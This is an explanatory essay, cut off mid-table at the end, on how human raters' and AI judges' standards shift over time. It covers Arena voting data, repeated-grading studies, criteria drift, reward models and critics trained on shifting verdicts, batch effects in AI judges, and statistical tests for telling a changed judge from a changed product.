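Voters later became less likely to reject both answers, according to figures that Peter Gostev of Arena presented in a talk, *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (2026). Before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, voters rejected both answers in 17% to 20% of battles between two of the top 25 models. The share fell to about 12% after OpenAI released o1, the first prominent reasoning model, and then to about 9%. For software questions that called for expertise, it fell from 23.5% in the second quarter of 2024 to 13% in the first quarter of 2026. It fell steeply from about 25% for mathematics, but much less for creative writing.

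The top 25 models were different each time, unlike in votes on frozen pairs, so these votes can't show whether people's standards kept rising. Standards may have levelled off, or they may have kept rising while the models improved faster. Gostev thinks that expectations rose and questions became harder, which is how he explains why the line for some subjects occasionally goes back up. In either case, people noticed the improvement once it was large enough, because the rejection rate would have stayed the same if their standards had exactly kept pace with the models.

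Arena also changed, which makes later votes harder to compare with earlier ones. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes a new version of the site, launched on 27 May 2025, that lets visitors continue a conversation after voting. Two new models then respond, each with an earlier answer as background. About 30% of votes now come from these later rounds, where a poor earlier answer could make the next one worse. The share of questions labelled as hard or about code also rose, partly because LMArena had switched to a different language model for labelling. The new labeller recognised 60% of the hard questions in a test set, up from 49% with the old one.

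LMArena has released 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025 with the votes on them, including votes of "both are bad". Unlike the log from 2023 and 2024, this release contains the full text of the questions and answers. Researchers could use it to find frozen models that were asked the same question at different times, or to show people the saved answers again and see whether they reach the same verdict.

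## Repeated grading of AI-generated work

A direct way to check whether someone's standard has moved is to have them judge the same item twice. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, did this with 63 researchers at Duke University, who rated research ideas in two waves, typically about three weeks apart. In each wave, a researcher rated seven ideas related to their field. Six came from an AI system, which supplied a partly different set the second time. The seventh came from a recent paper by other scientists and was the same in both waves. A language model had put it into the same format as the AI ideas. The researchers didn't know that one idea would return.

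The researchers scored each idea on eight qualities, such as originality and clarity, and gave it an overall score from 0 to 10. If the AI ideas scored higher in the second wave, either the ideas were better or the researchers had become more generous. The repeated idea can't have improved, so any change in its score must come from the researchers or their circumstances. That makes the repeated idea a stricter reference than the frozen models on Chatbot Arena, which can still be given different questions.

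Without a reference item, a study can't separate these explanations. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, had people evaluate chatbots in three rounds and reported that evaluators relied more on surface features as the tasks became denser. But the experimenters deliberately changed both the tasks and the rating forms between rounds, so the results can't show whether the evaluators' standards would have shifted if the material had stayed the same.

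### Unstable ratings without a clear common drift

On average, the repeated idea's overall score rose by 0.44 points (95% interval −0.12 to 1.01, P = 0.121). The researchers may have become more lenient by up to about one point, stayed the same, or become very slightly stricter. The estimate points towards leniency but doesn't establish a common drift in either direction, whereas voters on Arena became harsher.

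The study does show that individual ratings were unstable. Test-retest reliability was 0.59, where 1 would mean that every researcher gave the same score twice. The change in a researcher's score for the idea from one wave to the next had a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a change must exceed about 4.4 points before we can confidently treat it as more than ordinary inconsistency. So a researcher who gave the idea 4 in the first wave and 8 in the second may not have changed their standard.

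In several versions of the analysis, Zhang and colleagues excluded one researcher with an extreme change in score, and the average rise fell from 0.44 to 0.31. That implies this researcher had raised their score by eight or nine points out of ten. Across eight versions, the rise ranged from 0.31 to 0.48 and was statistically significant in only one, which excluded three people. If the true rise were 0.44, a study would need about 200 researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

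If the researchers did become more lenient, one possible reason is that they may have grown used to the survey. To check this, Zhang and colleagues had 24 other researchers rate all seven ideas twice, and scores rose by only 0.13 on average (95% interval −0.24 to 0.51). The team takes this as evidence that repeating the survey doesn't raise scores by itself. But the interval includes the first group's rise of 0.44, so familiarity could still explain all of it.

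Contrast is another possibility. The human-written idea scored well above the AI ideas in both waves, so researchers who had already read six weaker ideas might have appreciated it more the second time. Within a wave, the idea tended to score lower when better ideas came before it, but this effect wasn't statistically significant (P = 0.159). The experimenters couldn't test for contrast between waves because every researcher had seen AI ideas in the first wave.

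### A selector tuned to first-wave ratings

The AI system produced 100 ideas for each researcher, and a second program, the selector, chose which six to show. In the first wave, the selector scored the ideas on the eight qualities and combined the scores using weights that the experimenters picked by hand. The experimenters then tuned the selector to the first-wave ratings from 41 faculty members, including some who didn't take part in the second wave, so that it predicted people's scores more closely. For the second wave, the tuned selector chose six of the same 100 ideas. On average, 2.78 of the six had also appeared in the first wave.

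The AI ideas scored 0.29 points higher in the second wave, but the unchanged idea rose by 0.44 points over the same period, so the higher scores alone don't show that tuning worked. Zhang and colleagues subtracted each researcher's change on the unchanged idea from their change on the AI ideas, which turned the gain into a loss of 0.156 (95% interval −0.766 to 0.454). When they left out the ideas that appeared in both waves, the same subtraction reduced a gain of 0.57 to 0.12 (P = 0.703).

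The correction shows that the raw gain is poor evidence of improvement, but it doesn't show that tuning failed, because the interval around the corrected figure includes a gain of 0.29. The corrected figure is uncertain partly because each correction depends on two ratings of one idea. Suppose a researcher raises the AI ideas from 5 to 5.5 on average but happens to raise the repeated idea from 5 to 8. The corrected change is then a loss of 2.5 points, mostly because of one erratic rating. Several repeated ideas per person would have made the correction more reliable, but Zhang and colleagues didn't want to lengthen a survey that already took 20 to 30 minutes.

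Zhang and colleagues interpret the result as a temporary gain that disappeared when the researchers' standards shifted. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of their data. They found no significant change in how much each quality counted towards the overall score. If the researchers had only become more generous overall, every idea's score would have risen by about the same amount and the top six would have stayed the same. General leniency can make a selector look better than it is, but a selector tuned to the old ratings would still choose just as well as before.

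A simpler explanation is that tuning may never have helped much. To test this, the experimenters would need second-wave researchers to rate ideas from both the tuned and untuned selectors in random order. The researchers would then judge both sets by the same standard, so the ratings would need no correction. Zhang and colleagues suggest a design of this kind, with a third set of ideas that a selector deliberately chooses to go against the researchers' preferences.

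### How criteria drift got its name

The researchers at Duke received a list of eight qualities to judge. People who build products with language models often have to write their own. For *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched nine of them do this and coined the term "criteria drift" for what they saw.

The participants tested a system that used GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and describe them. They used EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, prompts the user to mark some outputs as good or bad, and then selects automatic checks that agree with those marks. Each participant had up to 40 minutes and thought aloud while working.

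Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but had to grade outputs to discover their criteria. Many sounded unsure as they graded, saying things like "I guess". Two participants graded some outputs before choosing criteria, and one of them said that this had turned up rules that weren't in the system's instructions. Another participant, who had started with the criteria, thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

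Shankar and colleagues describe two types of drift, and five of the nine participants showed both. In the first, people wanted to add a criterion when they met a new kind of bad output. In the second, they reinterpreted an existing criterion. For example, two participants required the extracted items to be proper nouns. At first they marked an output as bad if even one item wasn't a proper noun, but after seeing how often this happened, they wanted to accept outputs in which most items were. Their flaw threshold for this criterion had risen, so they had become more lenient.

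Two participants disagreed about what the instruction not to extract hashtags meant, rather than about where to set a threshold on one scale. One came to think the system should leave out a company that appeared as a hashtag, such as "#Nike", while the other wanted the name listed without the symbol. EvalGen gave both of them the same check, which looked for the hashtag symbol and so suited only the second participant.

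Participant P8 twice marked an output as bad without believing it was, to be consistent with earlier grades. Many supervisors would ask for this consistency, but it means that consistent grades don't prove that a rater's opinion has stayed the same. Repeated items are also less informative, because a rater who recognises one may repeat the old grade to stay consistent. Zhang and colleagues concede that they can't rule out effects of familiarity.

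The mix of good and bad outputs probably didn't cause the drift, since all the outputs came from one model and nobody made bad ones rarer during the session. People seem to have refined their criteria because they were learning about the task. The study was small and qualitative, though, and had no hidden repeats, so it can show that people consciously revised their criteria, but not how much of the change in their grades came from these revisions.

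### Do criteria settle, or echo the outputs?

Shankar and colleagues doubt that a person's criteria will settle after grading enough outputs, because their participants adapted their criteria to the behaviour of the model they were grading, and another model would behave differently. They compare the situation to a court of law, where judges must keep refining their standards as new cases arise.

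Later work by an overlapping group had mixed results. In *Who's Keeping Score?*, Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) first watched 12 practitioners use a chat tool to refine scores that a language model had given to essays, CVs and other texts. The practitioners again discovered their criteria gradually, and one wondered whether the list would ever be complete. The researchers then built Attune, which derives criteria by comparing the texts with each other. When eight experts in fields such as medicine, law and education tried it, they checked the criteria early on, added and deleted a few, and rarely came back to them.

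The experts spent most of the remaining time adjusting how the criteria combined into scores. People can therefore stop changing their list of criteria while they are still changing their thresholds. The result may also have arisen partly because Attune gave people a list based on the texts they were about to score, and because the sessions left only 35 to 40 minutes for the task. One of the experts, who scored student essays, said that without a rubric "it is easy to be harsh for the first couple essays". If other graders do the same, they will become more lenient as they work, whether or not the essays improve.

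*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) separated the criteria people hold before seeing AI outputs from those they form afterwards. The study recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had used such professionals' services. Each participant read a request to a chatbot, such as a question about diet and Crohn's disease, and wrote criteria for a good answer. They then read three AI answers and revised or added to their criteria.

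Some of the added criteria addressed real faults in the answers. One dietitian ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling after an answer recommended them. In other cases, people seemed to turn something they had seen in an answer into a requirement. One answer opened by saying that a breakfast cereal was a poor choice for the user, and a dietitian then added that answers should state this right away. None of the ten professionals' initial criteria concerned visual formatting. After seeing the answers, the dietitians wrote an average of 1.4 criteria about it and the teachers 1.8.

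Szymanski and colleagues therefore ask whether this is true criteria drift or something more like overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its training examples. The dietitian may always have wanted a clear verdict at the start and only noticed this when an answer gave one. Or they may have liked that particular answer and would have praised a different structure if another answer had used it well.

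Their experiment can't settle the question, because everyone saw the same three answers. If researchers randomly gave people different sets of answers, a criterion people already held but hadn't put into words should appear whichever set they read, while one they picked up from the answers should appear mainly among people who saw the feature it describes. The experiment also needs a group that gets a second chance to write criteria without seeing any answers, since some of the additions may have come from having more time to think.

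Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write their criteria before they see any output, so that the output doesn't shape their standards. The dietitian's late addition about diets is a good reason to let experts add criteria after seeing output too. If they record which criteria they wrote before and which after, later readers can at least weight the two groups differently.

### Moved threshold, new criterion or chance

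A rater's verdict on the same answer can change for at least three reasons. The threshold may have moved, as with the proper nouns. The rater may have adopted a new criterion, such as a rule against flattery, which is a case of horizontal creep. Or the rater may be inconsistent.

Questionnaire researchers have made a similar distinction for decades. According to *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, Golembiewski distinguished in 1976 between recalibrating a scale ("beta change") and redefining what it measures ("gamma change"). In 1979, Howard and colleagues found that participants in a programme meant to reduce dogmatism rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, although they said in interviews that the programme had helped. Howard's group suspected that participants had learned to recognise their own dogmatism and were applying a stricter standard. They proposed a "then-test",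 in which people use their new standard to re-rate their earlier selves after the programme. This is easier for raters of AI output, who can reread an old answer instead of relying on memory.

Inconsistency alone can produce many reversals. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of AI responses twice, three days apart. They preferred the same response in only 68% of 75 comparisons, so comparative verdicts can be unstable too. Choices of "slightly better" were so unreliable that the experimenters used only the "much better" ones to test their models. Such reversals can happen even when raters are paying attention. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, annotators changed a third of their overall ratings on repeated pairs. They also received pairs of identical responses as a test of attention, and gave these the top similarity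 score in 46 of 48 cases.

The direction of the reversals helps distinguish chance from a real change. The invented rater from the first section has a threshold of 5 and fails 27% of answers of severity 4. Suppose this rater grades 100 such answers twice, without remembering the first verdicts, and 30 of them flatter the user. The table compares the results if nothing changes, if the threshold drops to 4, and if the rater keeps the old threshold but starts to fail every flattering answer.

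| What changed | Pass, then fail | Fail, then pass | Fails the first time | Fails the second time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 20 | 27 | 27 |
| Threshold drops from 5 to 4 | 37 | 13 | 27 | 50 |
| New rule against flattery | 36 | 14 | 27 | 49 |

In the first row, the rater reverses 40 verdicts out of 100, but the reversals cancel out. In the other two, most reversals go from pass to fail, so the rater's grading has changed. But the totals in these two rows are almost the same, so a supervisor who saw only the totals couldn't tell a lower threshold from a new rule.

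Sorting the answers by whether they flatter the user shows whether the rater lowered the threshold or added a rule against flattery. A lower threshold should affect flattering and plain answers equally. With a new rule, the 70 plain answers should show about 14 reversals in each direction, while the 30 flattering ones should show about 22 from pass to fail and none the other way. The difference is even clearer for answers with no factual fault (severity 0). Lowering the threshold from 5 to 4 raises the chance of failing one only from under 1% to about 2%, whereas a rater using the new rule fails every one that flatters.

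Asking raters which of two answers is better can also help distinguish a new criterion from a lower threshold, since a new criterion can reverse their preference, unlike a lower threshold. For example, raters may now reject a flattering answer they previously preferred.

This method works only if the supervisor knows which feature to look for. Asking raters to give a reason with each verdict can reveal an unexpected new criterion, though people's reasons don't always match what drives their decisions. Zhang and colleagues used regression to estimate how much each of their eight qualities counted in each wave. This could have detected a change in the weights of those eight, but not a ninth quality that the researchers had begun to care about.

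Statistical models can't always separate the causes either. *Response shift after coronary revascularization* analysed questionnaires that heart patients completed before and after a procedure to restore blood flow. One area of life became more important to the patients' overall physical health score, which the study classed as a change in priorities. In another, patients gave lower scores than their overall health predicted, which it classed as recalibration. Both effects were small. *Critical examination of current response shift methods* warns that an apparent change in priorities may really be a recalibration that affects only part of the scale. Similarly, a rater who becomes stricter only about very unclear answers could appear to have decided that clarity matters more.

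The choice of answers to regrade can also make a rater's threshold appear to shift when it hasn't. If a supervisor asks for second verdicts only on answers that passed, every reversal goes from pass to fail. The invented rater, with an unchanged threshold, would fail 27% of the severity-4 answers that had passed the first time, and the supervisor might conclude that the rater had become much stricter. The second round therefore has to include answers that failed too.

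## When raters' verdicts train the next evaluator

People can't read every answer a model produces during training, so developers train a reward model to predict how people would rate an answer and use it to score the rest. Some also train AI critics, which point out faults for people to check. Both learn from human verdicts. If raters become stricter as outputs improve, the reward models and critics may learn the stricter standard, and the next model may be trained to meet it. Raters then judge that model's cleaner answers.

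### Removing everything the raters flag

In this hypothetical example, raters follow the range-frequency formula with w = 0.5, flagging an answer when the average of its place in the range and its rank exceeds one half. At first the answers are spread evenly over severities from 0 to 100, and the raters remember that whole range throughout. After each round of verdicts, the developer trains the model until it no longer produces anything the raters flagged. The remaining answers are again spread evenly.

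If the worst current answer has severity M, an answer of severity s lies at s/100 in the remembered range and has a rank of s/M. The average of the two reaches one half at the threshold

T = 100M / (100 + M)

and T then becomes the next generation's M.

| Generation | Worst answer | Threshold | Share flagged | Share flagged if the threshold stayed at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 50% | 50% |
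| 2 | 50 | 33 | 33% | 0% |
| 3 | 33 | 25 | 25% | 0% |
| 4 | 25 | 20 | 20% | 0% |

In the fourth generation, raters still flag a fifth of the answers, although the worst remaining flaw has a severity of 25 and raters in the first generation would easily have accepted it. Without anyone deciding to, the developer has spent two more rounds of training on removing flaws that the original raters accepted, though removing them may be worthwhile.

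The result depends heavily on what raters remember. If they forgot the old answers and used only the current range, they would flag the worse half of every generation, whatever the value of w. Raters who judged only by rank would do the same. Raters who judged only by the remembered range would flag nothing after the first round.

Training also can't realistically remove every flagged answer. If it removed only half, the second threshold would be 43 instead of 33. Users may ask a better model harder questions, which would bring back severe faults and slow the decline further.

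### Old verdicts and new ones in one training set

A reward model that learns only from the latest verdicts should follow the raters' current threshold. Developers may prefer to keep the old verdicts as well, since they paid for them. Suppose the raters in the example judge 1,000 answers per generation and the developer pools all 4,000 verdicts. Answers of severity 40 passed in the first generation and failed in the second. The second generation's answers cover half as wide a range, so twice as many fall near severity 40, and two thirds of the pooled verdicts there are "flawed". At severity 22, where only the fourth generation's verdicts are "flawed", the share is 40%.

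A reward model that has no information about when each verdict was given will learn these proportions. If it flags whatever raters flagged more than half the time, its threshold will be 33, which is stricter than the first raters' threshold, more lenient than the current raters', and one that raters held only briefly.

A shift in raters' thresholds should affect comparisons less than individual verdicts. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model that critiques computer code. Contractors ranked four critiques of the same code side by side, and a reward model learned to predict their rankings. The team chose this method partly because people's ratings are more consistent within a comparison than across separate ones. A reward model trained only on rankings learns an order but no pass mark, so someone still has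 to choose the score below which an answer counts as bad, and that person's threshold can shift too.

No study found so far follows shifts in human thresholds through several generations of evaluators. The closest evidence covers single generations. For example, the networks largely reproduced the errors in blood-cell labels, and the selector of research ideas showed no clear gain after it was tuned to one wave of ratings. McAleese and colleagues considered it too expensive to run separate training loops with stricter and more lenient critics, even for one generation.

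### What minimising error does to a boundary

A machine evaluator might also shift on its own when flaws become rare. Albrecht and Spektor tested this with a small recurrent network, which processes items in order and retains some memory of earlier ones. Each item was a number between 0 and 1. Numbers above 0.5 mostly belonged to one category and lower numbers to the other. The network trained on 500 numbers drawn evenly from the whole range, then on another 500, 90% of which came from the lower half.

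In a test with the lopsided mix, the network recognised about 100% of the common category but only 61% of the rare one. When it assigned an item to the rare category, it was right 99% of the time. A person who had widened the rare category would show the opposite pattern, catching nearly all its members but raising many false alarms.

Minimising error can produce this result, because an uncertain item is more likely to belong to the common category. In general,

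odds of "rare" given the evidence = (how much better the evidence fits "rare") × (odds of "rare" beforehand)

With prior odds of one to nine, "rare" is the better guess only if the evidence fits it more than nine times as well as it fits "common". People who get feedback narrow a rare category in much the same way. Albrecht and Spektor compare their test to the experiments without feedback because the network got none during testing, but it had learned only from labelled examples, which are a form of feedback.

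The recall of 0.61 is weaker evidence of a moved boundary than it looks. Only about 100 of the 999 test items should have come from the upper half, yet 161 are counted as rare in the results. If the labels were drawn at random from the experimenters' S-shaped curve, some numbers just below 0.5 would get the rare label by chance, and we would expect 155 rare items. A network whose boundary had stayed at exactly 0.5 would then have a recall of about 0.60. Networks trained only on an even mix gave similar results, although that training should not bias them toward either category.

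The argument about error still applies when an evaluator is unsure, for example about a long answer that might contain a mistake it can't check. If most of its training answers were acceptable, it should lean towards "acceptable". But for an evaluator trained on human verdicts, an error is a disagreement with the raters, so it will also tend to learn whatever threshold they had when they labelled the answers. If their threshold had shifted, the evaluator could therefore learn the shifted threshold without ever shifting its own.

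### Critics that find bugs and invent them

CriticGPT was meant to help people notice more flaws. To train it, contractors hid subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, then ranked critiques of the altered code. CriticGPT caught more of these planted bugs than contractors who typically spent 50 minutes on a review. For bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, people preferred the AI-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

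CriticGPT produced far more nitpicks and invented bugs than people did. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT produced fewer than it did alone, but more than unaided contractors. It was hard to get more real bugs without more spurious ones, because a critique that makes more claims is more likely to include both. McAleese and colleagues could adjust the length of the critiques but didn't know which balance of real and spurious bugs would be best for training. Most of the code that CriticGPT trained on contained a planted bug, which may have biased it toward reporting one.

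The team also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless". When the critic flagged a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters lowered the ratings of "flawless" answers this much only 6% of the time.

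Some of this difference must reflect real faults that the first rater overlooked. But the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem, so those answers were probably worse to begin with. A critique may also persuade a reviewer to object to something they would otherwise have accepted. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics could introduce consistent new biases into the labels.

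### False alarms when real bugs are rare

Critic models have improved greatly since 2024, but they still raise false alarms. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 code patches, each at three levels of effort. All the patches had passed a standard set of tests, but stricter tests and a later check of the labels showed that 55 were wrong. Across the nine combinations of model and effort, the reviewers rejected wrong patches in 205 of 495 reviews (41%) and correct ones in 27 of 315 (8.6%).

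The table applies these two rates to 1,000 patches as wrong ones become rarer. Shen and colleagues estimate that 16.7% of AI-written patches of this kind are wrong. The other shares of wrong patches in the table are hypothetical.

| Share of patches that are wrong | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches rejected | False alarms as a share of all rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 207 | 43 | 17% |
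| 16.7% | 69 | 71 | 51% |
| 5% | 21 | 81 | 80% |
| 1% | 4 | 85 | 95% |

Between the second row and the last, wrong patches fall by 94%, from 167 to 10, but rejections fall by only about a third, from 140 to 89. A manager could easily mistake this for concept change, although the reviewer's threshold hasn't changed. If the developer used the rejections in the last row as training data, 95% of the "flawed" examples would be correct patches.

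Most of the 27 false alarms, however, pointed to real behaviour that the official fix shares, according to an analysis by Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, two of the three models that had done the reviewing. No person checked that analysis. The reviewers apparently applied a stricter standard than the project's programmers. Whether a patch is wrong can be just as debatable, since for 32 of the 55 wrong patches the original bug report may not require what the failing test checks.

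The same arithmetic distorts estimates of how common a problem is. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* gives a formula for this error, relative to the true share θ, when an AI labeller has a recall of r and a false-positive rate of f. The 2026 paper puts it at roughly

f/θ − (1 − r + f)

When θ is small, the first term dominates. In the last row of the table, the error is about 7.9 percentage points, so a true share of 1% is measured as 8.9%. Someone who knows both error rates can recover the true share by calculating (measured share − f) / (r − f). But if they believed the false-positive rate was 8% instead of 8.6%, they would get 2.7% instead of 1%.

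A reviewer whose judgment hasn't changed also looks worse when flaws are rare. In the table, the proportion of rejections that are justified falls from 49% in the second row to 5% in the last. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) therefore recommends averaging the success rates on flawed and sound items, which gives 66% in every row. That average is useful for comparing reviewers, but a programmer can't tell from it that 85 of the 89 rejected patches are fine.

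Programmers already face this problem. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes how curl, a widely used program for transferring data, permanently ended its rewards for reporting security bugs after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. People chose what to submit, so this figure doesn't measure any one critic's accuracy.

Adding more AI reviewers may not help. In the same work, more than 80 AI agents, some instructed to look for objections, all agreed that the encryption software OpenSSL had a security flaw, which a single practical test disproved. Reading the same code repeatedly and keeping every complaint also leads to more correct patches being rejected. If each reading independently rejected 8.6% of correct patches, five readings would reject 36% of them. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), which pools repeated readings in this way, therefore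 reports the false-positive rate beside every figure for bugs found.

### AI judges and the mix of items in a prompt

The reviewers in the patch experiment saw one patch at a time, so the other patches couldn't influence them. Developers often put many items into one prompt to save money, and an AI judge's verdict on one item can then depend on the others.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, gave older models several passages to score from 0 to 3 for relevance to a question. The models usually scored middling passages lower after highly relevant ones than after irrelevant ones. For a question about the life cycle of fleas, a GPT-4 model gave middling passages an average of 0.88 after four highly relevant passages and 1.74 after four irrelevant ones. People's flaw thresholds move in the same direction when most answers are good. However, LLaMa2-70B showed a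 slight reversal in longer batches.

Attempts to correct the effect with instructions had uneven results. In *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) told models to imitate various personalities. Imitating a highly agreeable personality reduced the effect in all eight set-ups for both Llama 3 models, but in none for GPT-3.5.

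*Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (Hida, Ribeiro and Hida, 2026) is the closest test of prevalence. Two models decided which studies were relevant to each of five literature reviews, first one study at a time and then in batches of 20. The table shows how batching changed the percentage of studies each model included.

| Share of studies that were relevant | Llama 3.3 70B, change in points | GPT-5-mini, change in points |
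|---|---|---|
| 2.9% | +7.8 | −0.7 |
| 3.5% | +4.3 | +0.6 |
| 10.5% | +3.5 | −0.3 |
| 17.4% | +10.5 | +6.0 |
| 53.0% | −25.3 | −11.0 |

Llama's results look like concept change, since it included more studies when relevant ones were rare and fewer when they were common. GPT-5-mini showed no clear pattern in the first four reviews. But the reviews covered different subjects, and only one had a high share of relevant studies, so something other than prevalence could explain the differences between them. Hida and colleagues suggest that a model may tend to include a moderate share of any batch. Telling Llama the true share of relevant studies changed none of its 6,642 batched decisions. A stronger test would put the same borderline studies into batches with different shares of relevant ones.

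Earlier verdicts in a conversation can also influence a model's judgments. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, tested 11 models on the same items after histories in which 90% of the verdicts were "yes" or 90% were "no". Temkit concluded that models drift towards the prevailing verdict, but the results don't clearly support that direction. By the paper's own definition, the average score of −0.107 after mostly "no" histories means that models said "no" less often than with no history. In a follow-up with one model, both kinds of history raised the probability of "yes". The evidence is clearer that the effect was about twice as strong on items where a model was initially unsure, and that five earlier verdicts had as much influence as fifty.

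A model's verdict on an item can change when the batch it is judged in is reshuffled at random. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) sorted the same 2,000 items into new random batches of 25, without deliberately varying the share of bad ones. For five small models, this changed 11% to 22% of decisions about harmful comments and students' answers. The models' overall ability to tell good items from bad hardly changed, so an ordinary accuracy check would probably have missed the effect. Most of it came from the order of the items, and a smaller part came from which items shared a batch. On star ratings of reviews, an easier task, only 3% to 4% of decisions changed.

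Other kinds of context have mixed effects. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had six AI judges rate the same answers with and without other responses in view, and the judges reacted in opposite directions. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), most judges kept most of their safety verdicts when given additional context. Neither experiment varied how common flaws were.

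Temkit recommends judging each item in a fresh conversation, and Xie and Alanwar recommend the same for ambiguous items. This prevents the current mix of items from affecting a verdict, but the judge still has whatever threshold it learned in training. Judging an item alone also does not always bring the verdict closer to the human label. Xie and Alanwar compared verdicts on items judged alone with majority votes over fifteen batches. Where the two differed, the majority vote matched the human label more often in four of ten combinations of model and task.

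## Telling a changed judge from a changed system

People who complain that a chatbot has got worse are sometimes right. In late summer 2025, users of Claude reported poorer answers. Its developer, Anthropic, confirmed on 12 September that it had identified the causes, in an incident notice titled *Model output quality* (2025). Five days later, the company blamed three infrastructure bugs that had degraded answers on and off since August (quoted in Willison, 2025). In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

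In spring 2026, users again complained for weeks, mainly about Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. On 4 March the company reduced the default amount of reasoning to shorten delays. On 26 March it introduced a bug that made the tool keep discarding its earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour. On 16 April it instructed the models to keep their answers short. Each change affected different users at different times, so the decline looked broad and inconsistent. At first Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and its own tests didn't reproduce the problems. It later ran a broader set of tests, and one of them showed a 3% drop from the instruction to be brief.

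Rising expectations did not explain these complaints. The spring episode also shows that a product can change while its model stays the same. People who used the models through the tool got worse answers, while programmers who called the same models directly were unaffected. To be sure that the material hasn't changed, a company has to save the answers themselves and have people judge those again.

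### Subtracting the change in the judge

Suppose raters accept 80% of a chatbot's answers in March and 76% in September. In both months they also judge a set of saved answers, mixed in with the new ones and not marked as old. They accept 70% of these reference items in March and 62% in September. (All these numbers are invented.) Then:

corrected change = (76 − 80) − (62 − 70) = +4 points

The saved answers can't have got worse, so the raters must have become stricter. If their strictness also lowered the chatbot's acceptance rate by 8 points, an unchanged chatbot would have fallen from 80% to 72%. The actual chatbot scored 76%, so on that assumption it improved by 4 points even though its acceptance rate fell.

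The correction assumes that the shift is the same in both sets, which may not be true. A stricter standard mostly affects borderline items, so it lowers the score of a set more if the set contains many of them. The table shows how much the answer depends on this assumption.

| Effect of the stricter standard | Expected September rate for an unchanged chatbot | Corrected change |
|---|---|---|
| The same number of points in both sets | 72% | +4 |
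| The same shift in log-odds in both sets | 73.7% | +2.3 |
| 20 points on borderline items, which make up 40% of the reference set but 10% of the chatbot's answers | 78% | −2 |

In the last row, the chatbot actually got worse, but the simple subtraction doesn't show it. The reference items should therefore resemble the current answers, especially in how many are borderline, and the same raters should judge both sets in the same sessions.

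Correction also makes the result noisier, because it uses four percentages instead of two. If each one came from 400 separate verdicts, the 95% interval around the +4 would extend about 9 points either way. Distinguishing +4 from zero would take about 1,900 verdicts per percentage. Judging the same saved answers both times helps, because differences between the answers then cancel out. The frozen pairs on Arena provided enough votes for a useful correction, but the single repeated idea in the Duke study did not.

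### A running test of the judge

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) presents a test for companies that monitor a product continuously and can't wait six months to compare two dates. An AI model judges the product's answers, and an alarm sounds when the scores drop. But the model's supplier may update the judge without notice, so the alarm could mean a worse product or a harsher judge.

Li sets aside a fixed collection of items with human scores that never change. After every few new answers, the judge scores one of these items again. With all scores between 0 and 1, the test calculates

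g = (judge's score − human score + 1) / 2

and compares it with q, the average of g over all the fixed items at the start. It does this by placing imaginary bets. The bettor starts with 1 unit of money, and after each re-scored item

new money = old money × [1 + λ(q − g)]

where λ is the size of the bet, which can depend only on earlier results. This bet makes money if the judge has become harsher. A second bet, with the sign reversed, makes money if the judge has become more lenient. If the judge hasn't changed, g averages q, so both bets are fair.

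Someone who starts with 1 unit and makes only fair bets has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, a result Jean Ville published in 1939. For chatbot answers, Li runs ten bets, two for each of five qualities such as helpfulness, and raises an alarm when any of them reaches 100. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 10%, however long monitoring continues. If q is 0.5, λ is 1 and a harsher judge lowers g to 0.4, the money grows by 10% with each re-scored item and passes 100 at the 49th.

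The more common method is to run an ordinary significance test at the 5% level after every new score. Each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm, and in Li's simulations this method raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs where nothing had changed.

A change in the product can't affect the fixed items, so only a changed judge should trigger the fixed-item alarm. However, a harsher judge can trigger both alarms, because it also lowers the product's scores. Li's rule therefore attributes the change to the judge if the fixed-item alarm sounds before the product alarm or within a set number of answers after it, and to the product otherwise.

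Li tested the rule on chatbot answers and on summaries, in runs of 1,200 items with a change after the first 300. Li actually changed the judge, by replacing the model with another or telling it to mark more strictly, but simulated the declines in the product. The table gives the results with 200 fixed items, one re-scored after every five answers, and an allowance of 300 answers in all rows except the last.

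| What changed | Chatbot answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No alarm in 58 of 60 runs | No alarm in 58 of 60 |
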